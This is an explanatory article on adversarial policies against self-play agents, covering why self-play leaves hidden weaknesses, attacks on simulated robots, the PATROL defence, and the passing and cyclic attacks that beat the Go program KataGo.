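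A low average score is more conclusive than a high one. A policy's guaranteed score cannot be higher than its average against any set of opponents, so a low average proves that the policy is exploitable.

### Positions that self-play never reaches

A program can also keep a weakness without cycling or forgetting, because its training games never reach the position where the error occurs. Suppose a player can choose between two moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.99 and a value of 0 (a draw). It gives B a probability of 0.01 and a value of −0.8 (a probable loss), although B actually wins against this network.

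The search formula described earlier shows why the program may not discover this. With c = 1 and an initial Q of 0 for untried moves, the search first tries B after about 100 visits, and the network returns its wrong estimate of −0.8. The search doesn't try B again until the bonus of 0.01 · √N / 2 makes up for that low value, which takes about 26,000 visits. A search of 800 visits therefore examines B once and A 799 times.

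Training then makes the problem worse, because the network learns to imitate the search, which gave B a probability of only 1/800, or 0.00125. With this lower probability, the next search of 800 visits will barely reach B. Because the same network plays both sides, neither side plays B and the network gets no practice in answering it. An opponent with a different network can play B and win.

AlphaZero has two safeguards against this, which Trudeau and Bowling describe. It adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, and it picks its first few moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their visits. In this example, even if noise raised B's probability to 0.05, the search would not visit B a second time within 800 visits. Random choice would occasionally lead the program to play B, and a win would then begin to correct the error. But after the opening,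 AlphaZero always plays the most visited move, so this correction is much less likely later in the game. In Trudeau and Bowling's tests on a 9×9 Go board, AlphaZero learned best when it picked only the first two moves at random.

The network might also correctly rate B as a bad move that only one precise reply refutes, in which case self-play gives it no practice at finding that reply. The adversary that beat KataGo had a similar gap. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about the attack, noticed that the adversary often blundered after reaching a winning position. KataGo rarely punished these blunders, so the adversary had never learned to avoid them.

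Some errors only appear after a long series of unusual moves. If an attack needs ten specific moves in order, and the training opponent tries each with a probability of 0.05, all ten occur together with a probability of:

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001

The attack would come up in about one game in ten trillion. AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion positions. Even if every position had come from a different game, the chance of AlphaZero encountering the attack would have been about 0.03%.

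The attack is far more likely to occur if its moves can come in any order. Ten moves can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so if each remaining move still has a probability of 0.05 at every turn, the attack occurs about once in 2.8 million games. A large training run might produce it several times, but so few examples might not teach the network a general rule.

A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, another LessWrong discussion, gave a similar explanation for KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. Go players judge whether a group is in danger partly by its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The commenter suggested that a simple way of counting liberties would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so the network saw few examples that would train it to count more accurately. They were more than 70% confident that this lack of examples, together with the network's design, was the main cause.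 Researchers later trained a Go program with a different type of network, and cyclic attacks beat it too. That makes the network's design a less likely explanation, but a lack of examples remains plausible.

### How much a rare error costs

A rare error costs a program very little during training. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for a related quantity, the value of leaving a player one free decision when all its other moves are forced:

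gain = ρ · (v_free − v_forced)

Here ρ is the probability that play reaches the decision, v_free is the player's value with a free choice, and v_forced is its value without one. If play never reaches the decision, the choice is worth nothing.

If an agent makes an error in some position that turns a win into a loss, its score drops by 2 points. If self-play reaches that position once in a million games, the error lowers the average score by 0.000002 points per game, so training gets almost no signal to correct it. An adversary that can steer every game into that position gains the full 2 points each time.

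Kujur's experiments show that self-play can, by contrast, quickly exploit a weakness that the opponent encounters directly during training. Halfway through training in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, Kujur took away one player's ability to bet, so that the player could only check and then fold. The player's average result fell from −0.041 to −0.926, close to the minimum of −1, and the opponent learned to exploit the change in only about four games. When Kujur stopped all learning at the moment of the change, the result fell only to −0.141. A player that could still choose whether to call or fold after the opponent's bet averaged −0.065.

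These experiments support the expectation that a training opponent quickly finds errors that come up in ordinary play, which makes it more likely that the surviving errors lie outside ordinary play. But the games were small and Kujur created the weakness by changing the rules, so the experiments do not measure how well self-play covers a large game like Go.

### Starting games from other positions

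One way to reach neglected positions is to start training games there. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, starts each training game from either the normal starting position or one drawn at random from an archive, then continues with ordinary self-play. One version of the archive contains positions from earlier training games, and another also includes positions that the program examined during its searches but never played.

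The second kind of archive could correct the error involving move B. The search visits B once, so the position after B can enter the archive. When a training game starts from that position, the network plays both sides and learns from the result. An attack that needs ten unlikely moves is harder to correct, because the search may never reach the dangerous position and add it to the archive.

Trudeau and Bowling tested four variants of Go-Exploit against standard AlphaZero. At the end of training, the variants won 59% to 64% of their games in Connect Four and 64% to 67% in 9×9 Go. The variants also predicted results more accurately. In Go, their average squared errors were between 0.214 and 0.241 on positions from their own games, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero on positions from its own games. Greater variety may not be the only reason. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit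 finished about twice as many games per training step and had more results to learn from.

Trudeau and Bowling reported no test against a trained adversary. They matched the programs against each other and against MCTS-Solver, a search program that ran with up to 1,000 times as many iterations. A Go-Exploit program may have fewer hidden weaknesses than AlphaZero, or it may play better on average and have just as many.

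KataGo's training already varied the opening moves and occasionally branched off from a game by trying a different move, but KataGo was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. In December 2022, after the attack became known, its developers began starting 0.08% of training games from positions where the attack was under way. This change was much more targeted, but it required someone to find the attack first.

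### Local equilibria

More exploration may not help if each step towards a successful attack makes the attacker's results worse. Suppose an attack requires three changes to a player's usual policy. Each change costs 0.1 points on its own, two together cost 0.2, and all three together win the game for a score of +1. If a learner makes each change independently with probability p, its average score is:

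−0.3p + 1.3p³

At p = 0.05, the average is about −0.015, and increasing p slightly lowers it further. A learner that follows the slope will therefore reduce p to zero. The slope turns upwards only above p ≈ 0.28, where following it leads to the winning attack at p = 1.

At p = 0, the learner is in a *local equilibrium*, where no small change to its policy improves its result. A Nash equilibrium also rules out gains from large changes. Two copies of one network can settle in a local equilibrium and play almost evenly for the rest of training, even though an opponent with a very different policy could beat them both.

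Here the learner may try each change many times and correctly conclude that it loses points, whereas with move B the program had a false estimate and too little experience to correct it. More trials of each change alone would only confirm that it loses points. The learner would need to make all three changes together often enough to learn from the wins, or start from a policy that already does so regularly.

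An adversary has a better chance of finding such an attack because it doesn't have to start from the victim's policy. Wang and colleagues began with a randomly initialised network, partly to encourage the search for weaknesses rather than produce a stronger Go player. A random network loses almost every game against a strong victim, so they first trained it against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and gradually moved on to stronger ones.

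The cyclic attack's success is consistent with a local equilibrium in KataGo's self-play but does not show that there was one. A shortage of games with rings of stones would produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, researchers could start KataGo's self-play with a policy that already attempts the attack. If the attack won at first and KataGo then learned to defend against it, the original training had probably failed to explore far enough. If further training removed the attack before KataGo learned a defence, the attacker's incentives would be part of the problem.

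## Simulated robots beaten by opponents that barely move

Bansal and colleagues trained simulated robots against older versions of their opponents. In a well-known attack, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) stopped these robots from learning further and trained adversaries against them. The adversaries beat many of the robots, sometimes without ever standing up. This was the first clear demonstration that agents trained by self-play with deep neural networks can lose to such clumsy opponents.

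### Making the victim part of the environment

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents altered the agent's observations directly, for example by changing pixels in an image. Real attackers can rarely do this. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by doing something in front of it. Gleave and colleagues limited their adversaries in the same way. An adversary controlled only its own robot and had no access to the victim's network, but it could play against the victim any number of times.

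Holding the victim's policy fixed turns the game into a one-player problem for the adversary. The simulator needs an action from each robot at every step, and the fixed policy supplies the victim's. The adversary doesn't need to know that policy, because it learns from the effects of its own actions.

Gleave and colleagues searched for a best response using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Each adversary started from a random policy and received a positive reward at the end of a game if it won and a negative one if it lost or tied.

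Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps, so the adversaries needed less than 3% as much training.

The victim never learns from its defeats, which may make it easier to attack. Gleave and colleagues consider this setup realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a system and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

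### Results in four games

Each robot observed its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random seeds and tested the best one in 1,000 games.

| Game | Rules | What the adversary did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker wins if it fails | As blocker, lay on the ground in a contorted position | Won 86% of games, against 47% for a normal blocker |
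| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper | As goalkeeper, never stood up | Beat most victims more often than normal goalkeepers did |
| Sumo Humans | A humanoid robot wins if it is still standing after its opponent falls | Knelt in the centre of the ring | Very effective against one victim, but won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two |
| Sumo Ants | The same contest between four-legged robots | Found no effective attack | Performed poorly |

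The result in You Shall Not Pass shows that the runner and the blocker it trained against were not in a Nash equilibrium, because the blocker could do better by switching to a different policy.

In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls loses immediately, so the adversary could not win by lying down. Kneeling worked well against the first victim, which fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary. But against the other two victims, the best normal opponents won more often than the adversary did. The attack had therefore failed to find a best response, which shows that an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence that a victim is safe.

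### Why the runner loses to a blocker on the ground

The blocker might have won by getting in the runner's way, or the sight of it might have disrupted the runner's movements. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position, so the runner could not see what the blocker was doing. They left everything else unchanged.

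| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

The blindfolded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, so the adversary was not physically stopping it. The runner could reach the line, but its network responded badly to the adversary's position. Seeing the opponent helped the runner against a normal blocker but hurt it badly against the adversary. Extra information would never hurt an ideal decision-maker, because it could always ignore that information.

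The blindfold test also offers some evidence about whether training created the weakness. Self-play taught the runner to respond to its opponent's position, and the adversary exploits that response, so training probably contributed. But an untrained network also responds arbitrarily to every input, and self-play may never have corrected the runner's response to a blocker on the ground. Attacking saved copies from earlier in the runner's training might distinguish these explanations, but Gleave and colleagues used only the finished robots that Bansal's team had released.

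Two other opponents were used to test whether any unfamiliar behaviour would beat the victims. One moved at random, and the other applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the two sumo games. In those games, the victims could therefore cope with strange opponents in general, and the adversary's training had found a more specific weakness. In Kick and Defend, however, the random and limp opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.

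Gleave and colleagues also recorded the outputs of 128 artificial neurons in a victim's network during games against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. Under this model, the activity was least likely in games against the adversary, but only slightly more likely in games against the random opponent. Since the random opponent almost never won in three of the four games, unusual activity is not enough to make a victim lose. In Sumo Humans, the activity was as unusual against the random opponent as it was even against normal opponents whose games had not been used to fit the model.

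The opponent's body may matter too. A humanoid's joints contribute 24 numbers to the victim's observation, compared with 15 for an ant, and the adversaries did much better in Sumo Humans than in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because classifiers also seem easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. But the four-legged ant may also be harder to knock over, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimensions.

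Lim and Soh later showed that an attack can work with far fewer dimensions. In their box-carrying task, the adversary could vary only the human's two coordinates and the number of boxes the human held, yet it could still stop the robot. More dimensions may still make an attack easier to find.

### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner in You Shall Not Pass by training it further in two ways. One copy trained only against the known adversary, and the other against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game.

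Both methods cut the known adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. But retraining against only the adversary created a new weakness, because the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker, which it had handled much better before. The runner with mixed training did better, although the normal blocker won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before retraining. (The starting rates of 87% and 48% differ by a percentage point from those in the earlier tests.)

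Gleave and colleagues next froze the retrained runners and trained a new adversary against each. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner. They also lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it.

The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it was already vulnerable to them before the repair, and retraining did not remove that vulnerability. The win rates alone do not show whether the original runner fell for the same reason as the retrained ones. It might have tripped, or seeing a robot on the ground might have been enough to make it fall.

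The new adversaries had to change tactics and make physical contact, which suggests that the retrained runners were harder to confuse. Gleave and colleagues suggested that retraining repeatedly against a growing set of adversaries might protect against a wider range of attacks, but they did not test this.

### Whether the victims were too weak to matter

These results would be less surprising if the victims were poor players, and there is some evidence that they were. In Kick and Defend, the kicker sometimes failed to score against a goalkeeper that made no attempt to save the ball. In Sumo Humans, one victim lost more than 62% of its games to its best normal opponent.

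The runner in You Shall Not Pass had the physical skills to beat the adversary. It almost always beat random and motionless blockers, and it beat the adversary 99% of the time when it could not see its opponent. But the robot experiments cannot rule out the possibility that a better-trained runner would have learned to ignore a robot lying on the ground. Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo better answers this objection, because KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level.

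### Stronger attacks on the same robots

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack in You Shall Not Pass and found it less reliable than the original figures suggested. They ran Gleave's method from eight random starting points, and the average win rate was only slightly above 50%. Gleave and colleagues had reported the best of five runs, which makes sense for judging the danger because an attacker can also train several adversaries and keep the best. However, a single run may well miss the weakness.

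PPO improves the adversary's results without aiming at any particular kind of error. Wu and colleagues added an extra term to its objective that favours actions likely to throw the victim off course. In simplified notation, it is:

‖a_v′ − a_v‖ − ‖o_v′ − o_v‖

Here o_v is what the victim observes next and a_v is how it responds. The primed versions are predictions for a different adversary action. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation produces a large change in its behaviour.

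Calculating the extra term requires two additional networks, one to predict the victim's next observation and one to imitate its policy. The attacker must therefore be able to record what the victim observes and does. The method also varies the term's weight according to how strongly the adversary seems to influence the victim at each moment.

This raised the average win rate in You Shall Not Pass to about 60%, and the adversary reached 50% after 11 million training steps instead of 20 million. Using fixed weights instead of varying ones gave win rates of about 50%, no better than Gleave's method, and weights based on random estimates of influence gave about 40%. In a simulated version of the video game Pong, the new attack won 100% of games, compared with 90% for the old one.

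A different limitation appears in games that are not strictly zero-sum. Many simulated games penalise both players for a draw or give extra rewards along the way, so an adversary can increase its own reward without hurting the victim. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained the adversary to maximise the difference between its own expected reward and the victim's:

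V_adversary − V_victim

In a strictly zero-sum game, the new adversary's objective is equivalent to Gleave's. Its gain over Gleave's method was greatest in StarCraft II, a strategy game with a complicated system of intermediate rewards. The new adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for Gleave's method.

Guo and colleagues also repeated the blindfold test. The table gives the percentage of games that the victim won or drew.

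| Game | Gleave's method, normal victim | Gleave's method, blindfolded | Guo's method, normal victim | Guo's method, blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 45 | 97 | 14 | 94 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 | 97 | 26 | 98 |
| Sumo Humans | 65 | 68 | 53 | 67 |
| Sumo Ants | 91 | 95 | 86 | 87 |
| StarCraft II | 64 | 98 | 2 | 24 |

The first two rows confirm Gleave's explanation, since the victims recovered almost completely when they could not see the adversary. In Sumo Humans, hiding the adversary from the victim made little difference against Gleave's method and helped only moderately against the new one. Adversaries in that game may depend more on physical advantages, such as a stable kneeling position. In StarCraft II, the new adversary still won most games against a victim that could not see it, so it must have relied largely on something other than confusing the victim.

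The Sumo Ants figures are high because most of the games were draws. Under the rules Guo and colleagues used, a game is a draw if a robot falls out of the arena before touching its opponent. Their adversary learned to jump out deliberately, and it won or drew about 88% of its games. It was exploiting a flaw in the rules rather than a hidden weakness in the victim's policy, since the victim did not have to make any error. Gleave's team had changed the sumo rules so that falling out before contact counted as a loss.

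Other attacks change how the adversary is trained. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) adds imitation learning to the adversary's training. In Sumo Humans, the resulting adversary knelt on both knees and dodged the victim's attacks. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes changing the adversary's reward during training and concentrating on critical moments, when a single bad action by the victim does the most damage. Like the earlier attacks, this method influences the victim only through the adversary's own actions.

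### Retraining without forgetting

Wu and colleagues also found that retraining a victim only against an adversary can make it much worse at normal play. Their retrained runner beat the known adversary in more than 95% of games but won only 16.3% against a normal blocker, compared with about 53% for Gleave's original runner. In Pong, the retrained victim won 41.4% of games against a normal opponent. Wu and colleagues suspected that the retraining games were too narrow and proposed adding games against normal opponents.

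The mixed training that Guo and colleagues used in 2021 supports this explanation. In You Shall Not Pass, their victim won 60% of games against normal opponents before retraining and 59% afterwards. Its win rate did not fall in any of the other four games, and in StarCraft II it rose from 46% to 83%. The loss of normal skills is therefore avoidable, at least in these games, and depends on what the retraining games contain.

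The strength of the adversary used for retraining also matters. StarCraft II victims retrained against Gleave's weaker type of adversary won or drew only 4% of games against Guo's. Victims retrained against Guo's adversary won or drew 89% of games against it and 99% against Gleave's type. But these tests used known adversaries, so they do not show how the retrained victims would fare against a new one trained to beat them.

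### Searching for an equilibrium

Two years later, the same group acknowledged that this was a serious problem with retraining. In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that an attacker can easily get around the repair by training a new adversary against the repaired victim. They also showed that alternately retraining the victim and the adversary can fail to converge even in simple zero-sum games, and in their experiments the resulting policies remained vulnerable.

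Their alternative, also called PATROL, tries to find a Nash equilibrium during the original training. It works as follows:

1. Create several policies for each of the two roles. The main experiments used two per role.
2. For each policy, find the opponent in the other group that gives it the worst result.
3. Train each policy against that opponent for a while with PPO, then repeat the search.
4. At the end, play all the policies for one role against all those for the other and keep the strongest in each role.

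Self-play normally uses the latest opponent or a random older one, while PATROL always uses the most damaging opponent available. Guo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting pair of policies (π₁*, π₂*) approaches an equilibrium. For every possible π₁ and π₂, player 1's expected score V satisfies:

V(π₁, π₂*) − ε ≤ V(π₁*, π₂*) ≤ V(π₁*, π₂) + ε

The right-hand part means that no opponent can push player 1's score more than ε below what player 1 gets against its training partner. The left-hand part means the same for player 2. The error ε comes from estimating a policy's value from a limited number of games, and it shrinks as that number grows.

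Like the proof for fictitious play, this guarantee describes only what training approaches in the long run. It also does not ensure that the agent will win often. In You Shall Not Pass, one of the two PATROL players won only 24% of games against the other. Even if this pair had been in perfect equilibrium, the guarantee would have ensured only that this player's win rate did not fall below 24%.

The experimental results are nevertheless encouraging. Guo and colleagues trained new adversaries against the finished policies, using both Gleave's method and the attack that Wu's team developed. These adversaries won less often against PATROL's policies than against policies from three versions of self-play, although the differences in Sumo Ants were small. On average, they did no better against PATROL's policies than PATROL's own training partners did. Against ordinary self-play policies, they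 did better than the victims' training partners and still behaved strangely, but the strange behaviour disappeared when they played PATROL's policies.

These experiments show that a different choice of training opponents can greatly reduce the weaknesses that these attacks find. Others may remain, because both attacks can miss weaknesses, as the weaker results in Sumo Humans showed. An attack designed specifically against PATROL might do better.

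*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) also treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game and proposes adversarial training with mathematical guarantees. Such methods depend on the game having the right structure. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks in settings with more than two parties, where an agent outside the main contest can interfere with the victim. It reports that PATROL worked against the attack in a zero-sum game with one victim and one adversary, when the defender already knew about the attacker's agent. Guo and colleagues, however, designed PATROL for defenders without that knowledge.

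PATROL's guarantee also assumes that both players act at the same time, as the robots do. Guo and colleagues say the method could be adapted to turn-based games such as Go, but that the guarantee would no longer hold.

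## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They found two ways to beat it. In the *passing attack*, the adversary gets KataGo to end the game too early. In the *cyclic attack*, it lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring.

### The rules of Go that matter here

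Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to it are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

A group is *alive* if the opponent can never capture it. Most living groups surround at least two separate empty points. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that cannot escape capture is *dead*, even while its stones are still on the board.

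A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. Programs can't hold that discussion, so Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board automatically. Players get one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in an area that touches only their stones. The rules remove dead stones only where the player surrounding them could pass at every turn and still keep the area. White, who moves second, gets 6.5 extra points.

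### How strong KataGo is

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. They estimate that training it took at least 15,881 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computing on a V100, a processor designed for machine learning.

They also estimated its strength on the Elo scale, where a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 400-point lead therefore means winning about 91% of games. The top human player was rated 3,845.

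| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Among the top 500 players |
| 512 | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the top player |

These figures combine results between several programs and depend on the assumption that a rating means the same against every opponent, which the attacks show can fail. But there is other evidence of KataGo's strength. An early version beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

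### Searching with the victim's replies

The attack on KataGo works as follows:

1. Freeze KataGo. The attacker may show its network any position and read the output, but cannot see the network's parameters.
2. Play games between KataGo and the adversary, and train the adversary only on the positions where it was its turn to move.
3. Before each of the adversary's moves, run a tree search that takes KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network.
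4. When the adversary wins often enough, replace the victim with a stronger one. At first this means a later copy of the network, and afterwards the same network with more search.

The search in step 3 is the main change from AlphaZero's method. An ordinary search uses the player's own network to suggest the opponent's replies and treats the best reply it finds as the one the opponent will play. That makes sense in self-play, but an adversary using it would reject traps that only KataGo falls into.

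Suppose again that a trap wins against every reply except one. Once an ordinary search finds that reply, it spends most of its visits there and values the trap at close to −1. If KataGo's network plays the reply only 5% of the time, the adversarial search samples it in about one visit in twenty and values the trap at 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9.

This is accurate if KataGo plays without search. A victim that looks ahead may find the reply even if its network rates the move poorly, so the adversary will underestimate the victim. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a recursive version, which runs a full search for KataGo whenever it is KataGo's turn in the tree. This takes far more computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could require almost 2.5 million network evaluations.

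The adversary's network is small, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation as one by KataGo's network. The adversary can learn even from the early games it loses because, like KataGo, it trains to make additional predictions, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game.

### The passing attack

The passing adversary secures one corner, leaves some stones in the area that KataGo dominates, and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

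An example with invented numbers shows why KataGo loses. Suppose the adversary, playing Black, holds a corner worth 80 points and has three stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing White, has 70 stones, and the other 208 points are empty and connect to both colours. Human players would remove the three black stones and give White everything outside the corner, and White would win by about 200 points. Under the computer rules, the 208 empty points count for neither player. Black has 83 points and White has 70 plus the bonus of 6.5, so Black wins by 6.5.

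Playing with 600 visits, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. Its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because the games were too different from those in its self-play.

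Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that the attack depends on unusual scoring. They argue that the Tromp-Taylor rules should normally apply only after the players have captured all dead stones, and that KataGo has won these games by realistic standards.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its network receives the rules as an input, and no other ruleset was more common in its training. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. So KataGo did make an error, but it was about when to stop playing, and exploiting it would not help anyone win a game under human scoring.

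Even a little search gave KataGo considerable protection. With 8 visits per move, it lost only 15% of games to the standard attack but 88% to the recursive version. The adversary could not exploit KataGo when it used 32 or more visits per move.

Further self-play also seems to have reduced this weakness. A copy from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game against an opponent that made random legal moves. The most successful of several simple attacks on the latest network played random moves near the edge of the board and won 45% of games as White. This suggests that training was gradually correcting the passing weakness, although two copies are not enough to establish a trend.

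### A patch with a weakness of its own

Wang and colleagues next patched KataGo by hand, so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo's normal play only slightly, with the patched version winning 46% of games against the original, both without search and with 2,048 visits.

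But the patch introduced a different weakness. In a position known as *seki*, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both players should pass, but the patched KataGo had to move. In one such position, the original passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version lost its stones and lost the game by 25.5 points.

Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained an adversary that started from an early KataGo network. The adversary learned to set up these positions and consistently beat the patched version, but it lost to the original. This is clear evidence that a repair can create a weakness, although the cause here was a hand-written rule rather than training.

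### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo to look for a weakness that did not depend on passing. The adversary faced stronger victims over 28 stages. In the first eleven, it played successive copies of the network without search. In the rest, it played the latest copy with search, which increased from 2 visits to 131,072.

One member of the team later recalled that they had considered cancelling the run because they doubted the method could beat the patched KataGo. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped. If they had stopped earlier, the patched program would have appeared to resist the attack.

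The table gives the finished adversary's results. It used only 600 visits per move throughout.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

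The adversary won slightly more often against the original at 4,096 visits than against the patched version, so the patch did not cause this weakness. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they are less precise, and the difference between them could be due to chance. But even 72% is a very high win rate against a program that takes more than an hour per move at this setting on a powerful home computer.

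Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's total. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but the late games took a lot of compute because the victim searched so deeply. After using 7.6% of KataGo's compute, it already won 94% of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits.

The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it loses heavily if the trap fails. FAR AI, a research organisation where several of the team worked, has published some of the games. Its *Cyclic attack* lists ten against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

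The attack also needs a large board. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19 but formed rings and won games only on those 12×12 or larger. A test on the popular 9×9 board would not have revealed the weakness.

### How the adversary learned to beat search

Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, studied games from different stages of the adversary's training. Early on, the adversary won by a variety of tactics with no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties, though only some of these groups were rings. These attacks beat KataGo without search but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, most attacks used rings. Towards the end of training, the adversary learned to make its decisive move further ahead of the capture, which made the danger harder for search to find.

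Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by an earlier version of the adversary against a low-search victim with 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at 10 million visits. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the fastest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in the earlier games and 8.4 in the later ones.

They also took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 5,000 visits it found a correct move in two of them, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight. More search helps, but it does not solve the problem. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

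Pelrine's study also helps to explain why the adversary began to win less often against a very early copy of KataGo as it shifted to attacking large groups. Pelrine found no sign that this copy evaluated the positions better. When far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. KataGo may therefore have misjudged such groups from the start and become easier to exploit only when it stopped making these moves.

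### One game, move by move

FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows a typical game in which the adversary played White and the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits.

The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human player would have agreed. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary played close to the edges and let KataGo control the centre. The team suspects this made the later attack easier, because KataGo tends not to respond to moves in areas where it is already strong.

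At move 74, the adversary started to use its "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. KataGo's stones in the top left surrounded the square group and joined up to form a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary built a second wall around the outside. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring at any time with simple moves that even someone who had played for a few months might have found, but it did not. The game continued for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

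In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings back and forth first. FAR AI gives an example from a game at 4,096 visits, in which the adversary captured the ring at move 273:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
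| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |

The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

### What the ring does to the network

KataGo's network processes a position in about 40 layers. Each layer has 256 *channels*, each holding one number for every point on the board. To see where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. They made the change by moving one stone or switching the colour of one or two. This had almost no effect on the game, since the same groups were alive or dead and the best moves were the same. But in two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

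The clearest difference inside the network was in layer 26, where two or three channels changed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when the team compared the network with a later one that KataGo's developers had retrained on positions from the attack. These channels showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken in both positions of a pair, so they seem to respond to the ring itself rather than to any small change on the board.

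This does not prove that layer 26 causes the error. The retrained network began to differ noticeably from the original around layer 21, and the team did not test whether altering the suspicious channels improved KataGo's judgement. They suggest that the cause may lie in an earlier layer and that its effect may be strongest at layer 26.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network may judge how safe a group is by passing information along its connected stones. In a ring, the information would return to where it started, and the network would have no way to detect that it had already counted those stones. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has confirmed it. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine, but these evidently were not enough to prevent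 the error.

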